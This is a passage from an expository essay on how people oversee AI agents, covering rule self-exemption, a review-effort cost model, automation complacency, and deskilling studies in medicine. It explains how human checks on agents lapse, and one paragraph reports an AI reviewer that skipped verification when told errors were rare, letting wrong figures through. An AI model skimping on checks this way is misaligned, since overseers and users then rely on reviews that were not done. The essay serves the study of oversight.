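The simplest explanation is opportunity, since only people who control a check can skip it. The 35% who lied about the virtual die were mostly not powerful people, but they had a small incentive and, as far as they knew, privacy. A programmer who approves a command without reading it has both too. The two acts are not equally dishonest, and the programmer may not feel they are cheating at all, which would presumably make the check easier to skip.

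Weak enforcement is a separate factor from opportunity, because people who expect to be caught have less reason to use an opportunity to break a rule. The long duration of executives' frauds is consistent with weak enforcement at the top. A freelancer who supervises an AI agent may have no one enforcing the rules, so the only consequence of breaking them may be the damage the agent does to the freelancer's own project.

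Confidence in one's own skill could matter too. In *Consultant doctors' hand hygiene*, Westbury (2011) followed 19 senior British doctors on their ward rounds and interviewed them and two others. The doctors reliably cleaned their hands for tasks with a high or medium risk of infection, but often didn't for low-risk ones. They believed strongly in hand hygiene but complained, in part, that the guidelines and audits ignored how risky a task was, so they seem to have applied their own judgement in place of the rule. Similarly, UpGuard found that people who said they understood the security requirements for AI were more likely to use unapproved tools regularly. In TrustedTech's survey, 78% of decision-makers felt confident using AI at work, compared with 43% of other employees.

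Confidence would be a good reason to skip a check if it reflected skill and that skill lowered the risk. But people may also judge risk by what could happen to themselves. In the Chicago hospital, staff washed their hands 9% of the time when they entered a room and 36% of the time after touching a patient or something else likely to be contaminated. Lankford and colleagues point out that washing beforehand protects the patient, while washing afterwards also protects the worker. An overseer who feels sure that an action is safe may likewise mean safe for themselves.

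These explanations can all be true at once, and comparing senior and junior people at a single point in time can't separate them. The most useful study would follow the same people before and after a promotion and record which rules they break.

| Explanation | What would happen to people's rule-breaking on promotion | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Power changes people | It rises, even for rules that are no easier to escape than before | Limiting how much power one person holds |
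| Selection | It stays the same, but was already high among those who went on to be promoted | Promoting different people |
| Opportunity | It rises only for rules the new job lets them escape | Taking away the means of skipping the check |
| Weak enforcement | It rises only if fewer people now check their work | Audits by someone they don't command |
| Confidence | It rises as they become surer of their skill, mainly where skill seems relevant | Showing them the errors they have missed |

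An employer could run a cheaper test with developers who supervise AI agents. It could randomly choose which developers may turn off permission prompts, tell a random half of each group that an outsider will later review a sample of their approvals, and plant some harmless but obviously wrong commands. If developers who could turn off the prompts did so whether or not they expected a review, opportunity would matter most. If expecting a review made a large difference, enforcement would matter most. Comparing the developers' ratings of their own skill with how many planted commands they caught would show whether their confidence was justified.

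Until someone does this, it is best to accept only a modest version of the premise that people with authority over a rule tend to exempt themselves from it. Many people escape a rule when they can do so easily and privately, and people in authority often can. The evidence that authority itself makes them more likely to do so is thin. The modest version is also more relevant to user-overseers, because it doesn't depend on their having any rank. They also have a motive to skip checks, because checks take time.

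### Colleagues who see a senior skip the rule

When one person skips a check, the direct damage is limited to what that check would have stopped, but the total damage could be much larger if others follow their example. Lankford and colleagues studied this in the Chicago hospital, where trained observers spent 45 hours following staff in and out of patients' rooms. Staff washed their hands on 12 of 89 occasions (13%) when someone of higher rank in the room did not, and on 39% of all other occasions. Compared with staff who entered a room alone, those accompanied by a senior who didn't wash had about a fifth the odds of washing, and those with a peer who didn't wash had about two fifths the odds.

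Staff accompanied by a senior colleague who washed their hands were no more likely to wash their own than staff who came in alone. Lankford and colleagues took this to mean that role models mostly influence hand hygiene for the worse.

The researchers didn't randomly assign which seniors would wash, though, so part of the pattern may not be due to imitation. A senior and a junior could both have skipped washing because they were hurrying to deal with something urgent, or because they only stood at the end of the bed and talked. After adjusting for glove use, patient contact, invasive procedures and hospital building, and counting seniors and peers together, the researchers found that the odds of washing beside someone who didn't were 0.4 times as high as otherwise. That is still a large difference, but the observers couldn't measure everything that colleagues in a room have in common, so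 the true effect of a senior's example is probably smaller.

### After the Cummings journey

On 22 May 2020, British newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, had travelled 420 km during the Covid-19 lockdown to stay on his family's estate with his child and his wife, who had suspected Covid-19. Other prominent people had apologised and resigned after breaking the rules, but Cummings stayed in his post and the government defended him. He had no formal authority over the lockdown, and some people argued that he had kept within the rules, so this may not have been self-exemption. But much of the public thought it was, so the case can show what people do when they believe that insiders have exempted themselves.

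Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, in *The Cummings effect* (2020), analysed 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people in Britain between 24 April and 11 June. Participants rated their confidence in their government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. Confidence in England fell from 22 May and dropped most steeply around 25 May, when Cummings made a televised statement. There was no similar fall in Scotland and Wales, where people rated their own devolved governments, or in confidence in the health service. This is good evidence that the affair damaged trust in the British government.

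The lack of any penalty for Cummings may have damaged trust as much as his journey did. Robert Dingwall, a sociologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to non-peer reviewed survey about the Cummings effect*, noted that Scotland's chief medical officer had to resign during the lockdown, but that it wasn't clear her case had done the same harm to trust. He said one reason was the decisive response to it. He also thought the Cummings affair might have been a "last straw" for people who had already seen other public figures break the rules.

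The evidence about behaviour is weaker. Fancourt and colleagues found that adherence to the guidelines was already falling before the story broke, and that the difference between England and the other two nations grew in the three weeks afterwards. But the nations were no longer under the same rules, because Johnson had announced on 10 May that England would begin to reopen, while Scotland and Wales kept their restrictions and message. Phone data showed more driving and walking while the story was in the news, but Calcea (2020), in *Has there been a “Cummings effect” on lockdown compliance?*, cautioned that a causal link was harder to prove.

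There were many other possible causes. *Compliance with the first UK covid-19 lockdown* found that non-compliance rose steadily from the end of March to the middle of May, as the weather warmed, and jumped when Johnson announced the reopening. All of this happened before the Cummings story was published. The government then replaced "stay at home" with the vaguer slogan "stay alert" and changed the rules repeatedly, and people's knowledge of the rules declined, according to *Public behaviour in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. Even the link between trust and obedience is uncertain. Boehm (2023) found that trust in the government's response was low throughout the study period, but could not say whether higher trust would have made people comply more.

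Some people seem to have reacted by following the rules more carefully. *Public compliance and COVID-19* (Jackson, Bradford and colleagues, 2020) surveyed a panel of just over 1,000 people in ten British cities in early June. Of those who had heard the story, 84% thought Cummings's actions were unjustified and 68% were angry about them. People kept less distance from others if they thought it was all right to bend the rules when they needed to, and this attitude was strongly associated with believing that people in power bend the rules too. But people who were angry with Cummings were more likely to comply, even after adjusting for the other attitudes in the survey. Jackson and colleagues suggest that he may have become an "anti-role model". These are correlations between attitudes and self-reported behaviour, and people who already took the rules seriously had more reason to be angry.

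Neville, Templeton and colleagues (2021) argue in *Social norms, social identities and the COVID‐19 pandemic* that people take their norms from groups they feel they belong to, which would fit both reactions. Those who saw Cummings and the government as part of their own group could conclude that breaking the rules was normal, while those who saw them as outsiders could comply to set themselves apart.

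If that is right, a team leader who stops checking an AI agent's work sets a more dangerous example than a distant executive who does the same. Programmers usually regard their team leader as one of them, and may copy the shortcut as a sensible way to work, much as a nurse might skip handwashing after seeing a doctor skip it. But they can only copy what they see. If the leader openly turns off the permission prompts, colleagues may do the same or object. If the leader keeps the prompts on but approves everything without reading it, colleagues see nothing to copy or object to, and they will go on relying on checks that the leader no longer makes.

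## When skipping a check pays: a model of review effort

A team leader who approves an agent's commands without reading them may be exposing colleagues to risks those colleagues believe someone has checked. Or the leader may have judged, correctly, that the commands are so rarely harmful that reading them wastes time. To tell which, we need to know how much time and effort a check takes, how much harm it prevents, and who would suffer that harm.

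A small model can keep these quantities separate. Its numbers are invented for illustration only, and its reviewer weighs benefits and drawbacks more exactly than any real person would.

### How long it pays to look

Suppose an AI agent asks a reviewer to approve an action. The model has six quantities:

- *t* is the number of minutes the reviewer spends on the action.
- *c* is what each minute costs the reviewer.
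- *p* is the probability that the action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- *k* measures how quickly the reviewer finds harm when it is there.
- *s* is the share of the loss that the reviewer bears.

The catch rate is 1 − exp(−*kt*). If *k* is 1, the reviewer catches 63% of harmful actions with one minute of review, 86% with two and 95% with three, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. The formula comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses it in a closely related model of people checking AI drafts and traces it to Koopman's work in the 1940s.

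The reviewer's own expected cost is the time spent plus their share of the loss from harmful actions they miss:

*ct* + *spL* exp(−*kt*)

Looking for longer costs *c* per minute. It also reduces the reviewer's expected loss, at a rate of *kpsL* exp(−*kt*) per minute, which shrinks as the search goes on. The reviewer should stop when the two rates are equal. At that point the chance of missing a harmful action is *c*/(*kpsL*), so:

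best catch rate = 1 − *c*/(*kpsL*)

If this is negative, the reviewer loses more than they gain from even the first second of looking, and the best catch rate for them is zero.

Now suppose a minute costs $2, *k* is 1, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a harmful action costs $20,000. The expected loss is then $20 per unchecked action. The total in the last column includes the reviewer's time and the whole expected loss, whoever bears it.

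| Situation | Time spent looking | Catch rate | Total cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer bears the whole loss | 2 min 18 s | 90% | $6.61 |
| Reviewer bears a fifth of it | 42 s | 50% | $11.39 |
| Reviewer bears a tenth of it | None | 0% | $20.00 |
| Reviewer bears the whole loss, but a minute costs $4 | 1 min 37 s | 80% | $10.44 |
| Reviewer bears the whole loss, and the AI is ten times safer | None | 0% | $2.00 |

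### Efficient and harmful neglect

Two of these reviewers approve everything unread, and their approval logs would look the same. The one with the safer AI is right to do so, because the expected loss is only $2 per action, and the first minute of checking would cost $2 and prevent about $1.26 of that loss. This is efficient neglect, meaning that even someone who bore the whole loss would skip the check.

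The reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss also does best for themselves by skipping the check, but at other people's expense. Checking for 2 minutes 18 seconds would cost the reviewer $4.61 and prevent $18 of expected loss, only $1.80 of which would have fallen on them. This is harmful neglect, because the check is worth its cost overall but not to the reviewer.

Neglect can also be partial. The reviewer who bears a fifth of the loss does look, but for less than a third of the 2 minutes 18 seconds that would be best overall. Looking for the full time would leave them $1.62 worse off per action and everyone else $6.40 better off. An organisation that only asks whether people review the AI's actions would miss this shortfall.

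The share of the loss that falls on the reviewer varies a lot between jobs. A programmer working alone on a project that nobody else uses bears nearly all of it. An employee whose agent leaks customers' data may bear very little, because the employee risks a reprimand while the customers risk fraud. The customers also have no say in how long the employee spends on the review.

In the model, expertise justifies quicker checks, but it justifies skipping them only if it also lowers the risk. A more expert reviewer finds harm faster. If *k* is 2 rather than 1, a reviewer who bears the whole loss should look for only a minute and a half, but would catch 95% of harmful actions instead of 90%. Expertise can therefore make worthwhile a check that a novice would be right to skip.

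### Why a safer AI may not mean less harm

The share of all actions that are harmful and get past the reviewer is *p* multiplied by the chance of missing a harmful action. This comes to *c*/(*ksL*), which doesn't depend on *p*. When the AI becomes safer, a reviewer who is still checking cuts back just enough to leave the number of missed harmful actions unchanged. In the example, a reviewer who bears the whole loss misses one harmful action per 10,000 actions, both before and after the AI becomes ten times safer. The improvement saves the reviewer time, but harm falls only if the AI becomes even safer, past the point where the reviewer stops checking.

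Lijo derives the same result, that "a better model makes the work faster, not cleaner." This result depends on the exact form of the catch rate, but an older study, *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), found something similar. It compared people who labelled data with help from a weaker or a stronger AI. Those with the stronger AI looked beyond its suggestions less often and were no more accurate (78% against 79%).

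An organisation could try to keep people checking by raising their stake in the outcome, but this gets expensive as the AI gets safer. To keep the catch rate at 90% when the AI becomes ten times safer, the organisation would have to raise the reviewer's share of the loss from $20,000 to $200,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. The paper proposes planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

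Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who studied a simpler case, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, they found that a rational organisation might respond by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, or by dropping human review and accepting occasional failures. Dropping review is sensible if the remaining risk is small, as it is with the safer AI in the example. The paradox is a problem when a failure would be so serious that the organisation still needs the checks.

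Safer actions can also do more harm in total if there are more of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

### What the model leaves out

The reviewer in the model knows how often the AI's actions are harmful. A real overseer has to guess, and guessing too low costs more than guessing too high. Suppose the reviewer bears the whole loss but thinks the AI is ten times safer than it is. They check nothing, which adds $13.39 to the total cost of each action. If they think it is ten times more dangerous than it is, they look for about twice as long as they should, which adds only $2.81.

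A reviewer who thinks harmful actions by the AI are ten times rarer than they are will behave like one who judges the risk correctly but bears only a tenth of the loss. Holding reviewers responsible for more of the damage should help if they are careless about other people's losses, but overconfident reviewers need better information about the AI's errors. Such information is hard to get. By Lijo's method, a reviewer would have to check about 30,000 actions in a row and find nothing wrong to be 95% sure that fewer than one in 10,000 was harmful.

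Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects AI reviewers, but did not test people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs against company filings, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. In a related test, it almost always checked either everything or nothing, whereas the review-effort model predicts gradual adjustment.

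People can be slow to adapt when an AI gets worse. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants made good final choices about 70% of the time with a reliable AI. When the AI's quality dropped, that rate fell to 21% over the next five trials and recovered only to 33% over the five after that. Their unaided judgement didn't change much.

The model also assumes that every minute of review takes the same effort and is equally useful. At 2 minutes 18 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take more than seven and a half hours, and by the end a tired reviewer would presumably find less per minute. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, so *k* may fall as the AI becomes safer. The model also leaves out unintended lapses of attention.

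Pride in their work can make people check more than is in their interest, but it can also make them reject good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who had been made to care about their image followed an AI slightly less often. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, yet they replaced some of its recommendations with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time.

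The model fits rare catastrophes worst. A one-in-five-million chance of losing $100 million has the same expected cost, $20, as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $20,000. But no reviewer can pay $100 million. If the most they can lose is $200,000 in savings and future earnings, they bear 0.2% of the loss and have almost no financial reason to check. The loss could also put the organisation out of business, so an average of $20 per action understates the risk.

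### Do people weigh checks this way?

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the costs and benefits in the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming an agent's changes as a cost-benefit decision. It cites a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with a check when it took less effort or when the cost of an error stood out more.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person may follow an AI they know to be less accurate than themselves, because thinking takes effort. If avoiding that effort is worth a tenth of the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer, someone who would be right 80% of the time can rationally accept the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time.

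They then gave 180 people distorted images to classify with an AI's help, and varied the pay. A bonus for solving an image alone, offered only where the AI was unsure, made people less likely to follow the AI when they shouldn't and improved their results. When the bonus applied to every image, some people worked alone to earn it even though this made them less accurate.

### A better AI and a less attentive recruiter

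Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, asked whether this response could be so strong that a better AI would lead to worse decisions. In his formal model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough to hire. An AI provides a signal, from which the recruiter estimates the probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can then follow the signal or make the effort to investigate, which guarantees a correct decision. They investigate only when the signal leaves enough doubt to justify the effort.

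If the AI is useless, the recruiter investigates everyone and makes no mistakes. The recruiter also makes no mistakes with a perfect AI, despite investigating no one. With an AI in between, the recruiter follows it whenever its prediction seems certain enough, and is sometimes wrong. Joint accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the AI improves.

For example, suppose half of all candidates are good and an investigation costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. Dell'Acqua's formulas then give these results:

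| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |

The better AI leads to slightly more mistakes, but it saves so much effort that the recruiter is better off overall. If the recruiter bears the full loss from a bad hire, this is efficient neglect. It becomes harmful when the employer loses more from a bad hire than the recruiter does.

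In the review-effort model, by contrast, a safer AI never leads to more harm per action. Dell'Acqua gets a different answer because his recruiter either investigates fully and finds everything, or skips the check and finds nothing. A small improvement in the AI can therefore make the recruiter stop doing a check that was working perfectly. Real checks probably lie between the two models. For example, a programmer can read a command more or less closely, but either opens the script it runs or doesn't.

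### The experiment with 181 recruiters

To test his theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform. He paid them their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the résumés from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew how good at maths each candidate was.

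He randomly assigned the recruiters to receive no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. He told them roughly how accurate their AI was. They assessed four résumés alone and eight with their AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32 résumés, which they assessed without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

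| AI the recruiter received | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| Bad (75% accurate) | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| Good (85% accurate) | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the good one, and followed their AI's recommendations less often. They did not open significantly more sections of the résumés, so they seem to have thought for longer about much the same information. Recruiters with the good AI took about as long as those with none, so it is more accurate to say that the bad AI slowed people down than that the good one made them less attentive.

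The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the good and bad AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The claim that the better AI led to worse decisions is based on the score that also rewarded recruiters for being confident when right and unsure when wrong, and the difference in that score was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

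The bad AI raised more experienced recruiters' share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points compared with having no AI, but made almost no difference to less experienced recruiters. With the perfect AI, more experienced recruiters gained less than the others, apparently because they overrode it more. These comparisons are uncertain because each group had only about 12 less experienced recruiters, but they suggest that experience makes people more willing to overrule an AI, which is useful only if the AI is wrong often enough.

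### Would the recruiters have done better asleep?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the good AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but using their own judgement brought this down to 74%. On this view, they were too attentive, and the employer should have taken them off the task. The results with the perfect AI support Collins. Recruiters knew that AI was almost always right, yet they still made the wrong decision about 15% of the time.

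Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more confident in the results on time and effort. Dell'Acqua told recruiters that the good AI made "a few" mistakes and the bad one "some", and that his team was "very pleased" with the good one and "pleased" with the bad one. This wording may have affected the recruiters more than the percentages did.

There seems to be no direct replication, but a larger experiment tested a similar idea. In the first stage of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 1,501 Americans saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true and then judged it themselves. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. But the loss of effort was too small to cancel out the benefit of better information, so the paper found no reason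 to hide the AI's confidence. In a second stage, showing people the AI's estimates raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, even though they made less effort.

Their participants were members of the public, not professionals, and the researchers varied one AI's confidence in each statement rather than comparing a good AI with a bad one. Still, the results are evidence against a general rule that better AI leads to worse decisions. They also support Collins's objection, because people would have done better by following the AI when it was fairly confident, and they outperformed it only on statements where its confidence was low.

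Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. It classified 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. If people had the final say on every statement and responded to its estimates as they had to the older model's, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. If they decided only the 14% of statements where its confidence was lowest, accuracy would be 86.7%, barely better than the model alone.

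These results apply less well to someone who supervises a coding agent. In both experiments, wrongly rejecting the AI's answer counted against people as much as wrongly accepting it. A programmer who rejects a harmless command usually loses a minute or two, but approving a harmful one can destroy other people's work. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a programmer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but catches none of the harmful ones.

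## Automation complacency: missing errors without deciding to

In the review-effort model, reviewers decide how long to look. Even a programmer who approves every command because harmful ones are rare has made a decision, though perhaps a bad one. But people also miss errors they intended to catch. They leave the check switched on, give it the time it seems to need, and still let a harmful action through. Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators explain this with two related ideas, automation complacency and automation bias.

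### Complacency, bias and self-exemption

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that most definitions involve a person who is monitoring an automated system and checks it less often than they should, which makes the system perform worse, usually because the person misses a malfunction. Missing a malfunction doesn't prove complacency, since checking rarely can be reasonable if the system hardly ever fails.

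Automation bias means following a system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when the advice is wrong. It can lead people to do something harmful because the system recommended it, which psychologists call an error of commission. It can also lead them to fail to act because the system raised no alarm, which is an error of omission.

A user shows complacency if they stop checking a coding agent's log after it has worked well for weeks, and so don't notice when it copies customer records to a public folder. They show automation bias if they ask the agent whether a folder is safe to delete and accept its yes without opening the folder. The two overlap because in both cases the user doesn't look at available evidence.

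Neither is self-exemption, because the person hasn't used any authority to get out of checking. A manager who has never waived a rule for anyone may catch as few errors as one who approves everything unread, and will sincerely say they check everything. Threats of punishment or appeals to fairness might deter people from exempting themselves, but will have much less effect on someone who already believes they are following the rule. The boundary can blur in practice, because an overseer may notice that their attention has drifted and decide not to refocus, and from then on they are choosing to skip the check.

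### Forty people in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. Across two experiments, 40 people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a PC-based flight simulator. They steered the aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those.

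For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures. They detected about a third, while people with alternating reliability detected about four fifths, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review.

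When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. So they could recognise a failure when they looked for one, but missed failures because their attention was divided between several tasks. User-overseers of AI nearly always have divided attention too, because they have their own work to do while the agent runs.

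The automation had to fail fairly often for the researchers to have anything to measure. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people monitor a system that fails once a year, though there is little reason to expect them to do better.

### Why steady reliability lowers detection

Parasuraman and Manzey's review explains complacency and automation bias as results of the same process of allocating attention:

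1. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, so they attend to whatever seems to need them most.
2. A system that seems dependable gets less attention. How much less depends on how consistent the system is, how busy the person is, and how readily that person trusts machines.
3. The system usually works, so looking away usually does no harm. The person learns that it is safe and looks even less.
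4. When the system does fail, the person hasn't seen the information that would reveal the failure. They miss it or follow the wrong advice.
5. If they find out, they start checking more carefully again. If they don't, they carry on as before.

People detect fewer errors when automation's reliability is steady, because nothing interrupts the third step. In the simulator, people whose automation became less reliable in alternating ten-minute periods kept finding new reasons to be suspicious. People whose automation had constant reliability had no such reminders, even when that reliability was low.

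The fifth step depends on feedback, which many overseers never get. If a coding agent exposes a password and a criminal uses it months later, the programmer who approved the command may never find out, and so may remember the approval as another time the agent worked properly.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that failures of an automated aid changed people's behaviour more than good experience with it did. This fits the idea that people adjust to what they have seen of a system, and suggests that overseers become complacent partly because they see too few of its mistakes.

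### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, and participants could check it by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds, so the researchers could record what participants had looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

In two earlier studies with similar simulations, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not checked all the readings needed to verify it. People who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to make this mistake.

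But a few people had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can miss wrong advice in three ways. They may check too little of the evidence, discount evidence that contradicts the advice, or look at that evidence without taking it in. In the last case, a log of their clicks would look like a complete and careful check. An organisation that measures oversight by whether people opened the right file, or how long they kept it open, can't detect this kind of failure.

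Searching for evidence can even make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the answers online. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After checking, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. They had made an effort, but they had already seen the model's answer and may have given more weight to evidence that supported it.

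In their other study, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions, 75% of which GPT-4 could answer correctly. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. Effort that helps people catch a system's errors can evidently also lead them to reject some of its correct answers, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did.

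### Losing the skill to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation also erodes overseers' ability to recognise errors even when they pay attention. Designers automate what they know how to, and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and someone who hasn't been running the process has only a vague idea of its current state. The person also has to take over in unusual situations, which require the most skill.

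Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand. Their successors won't have that experience. An organisation could therefore get good results from human oversight for years and wrongly conclude that the results will last.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. A programmer who no longer writes code becomes less familiar with the code they have to review, and may struggle to find and fix even simple problems. Someone who learns a new subject with an agent's help may never acquire the knowledge needed to supervise it. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

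Complacency could also create a feedback loop, because AI companies commonly use people's judgements to train their models. If overseers approve bad actions because they have stopped paying attention, and a company trains on those approvals, the next model may learn that the actions were acceptable. Companies could limit this by giving less weight to hurried approvals, but they would first have to know which ones were hurried.

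Much of the evidence cited in their position paper is indirect, including developers' own accounts, studies of critical thinking among people who use AI, and early findings on brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test would measure what share of errors the same overseers catch before and after several months of using agents. The closest thing to such a test comes from medicine.

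### Colonoscopies after exposure to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the tool's introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies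 and had practised for an average of nearly 28 years.

Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, found the result surprising and blamed it partly on overreliance, according to Fortune (2025). But the study was a before-and-after comparison, and AI wasn't the only change. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear drop. The odds of detecting an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who did not co-author the study, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

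Workload is one plausible alternative explanation. The doctors did at least 1,382 examinations in the later period (734 with AI and 648 without), about three quarters more than the 795 in the earlier one. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI.

The drop may also have mattered less to patients than the headline figure suggests. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after). They found cancer in six of the earlier examinations and eight of the later ones. There is no sign of a serious effect in these results, but the numbers are too small to rule one out.

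In a Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Study | Doctors | Detection before AI | Detection later, without AI |
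|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |

Neither Norwegian group showed a statistically significant change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss may disappear once the tool is gone. That would make the loss more like a habit of waiting for the computer to mark something than a loss of knowledge. Doctors also seem unlikely to forget in three months what they had practised for 28 years.

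The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied much on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps, so removing it may have had little effect on them. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors got worse at finding.

A three-year study at a single centre found no decline either. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced got better at finding them without it, while weaker ones stayed the same. The team included developers of the AI system, and the doctors might have improved over three years even if it had never been introduced. Overall, the evidence suggests that exposure to AI can sometimes affect unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that skill steadily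 erodes. It also offers little information about people who never learned to do the work without AI.

### When doctors receive wrong advice

The colonoscopy studies tested doctors after the AI was switched off. Other researchers have tested doctors while they receive advice, some of it deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

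| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effects are large, but the AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep using a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The figures also compare the radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

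More recent experiments have used real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half received accurate advice in every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

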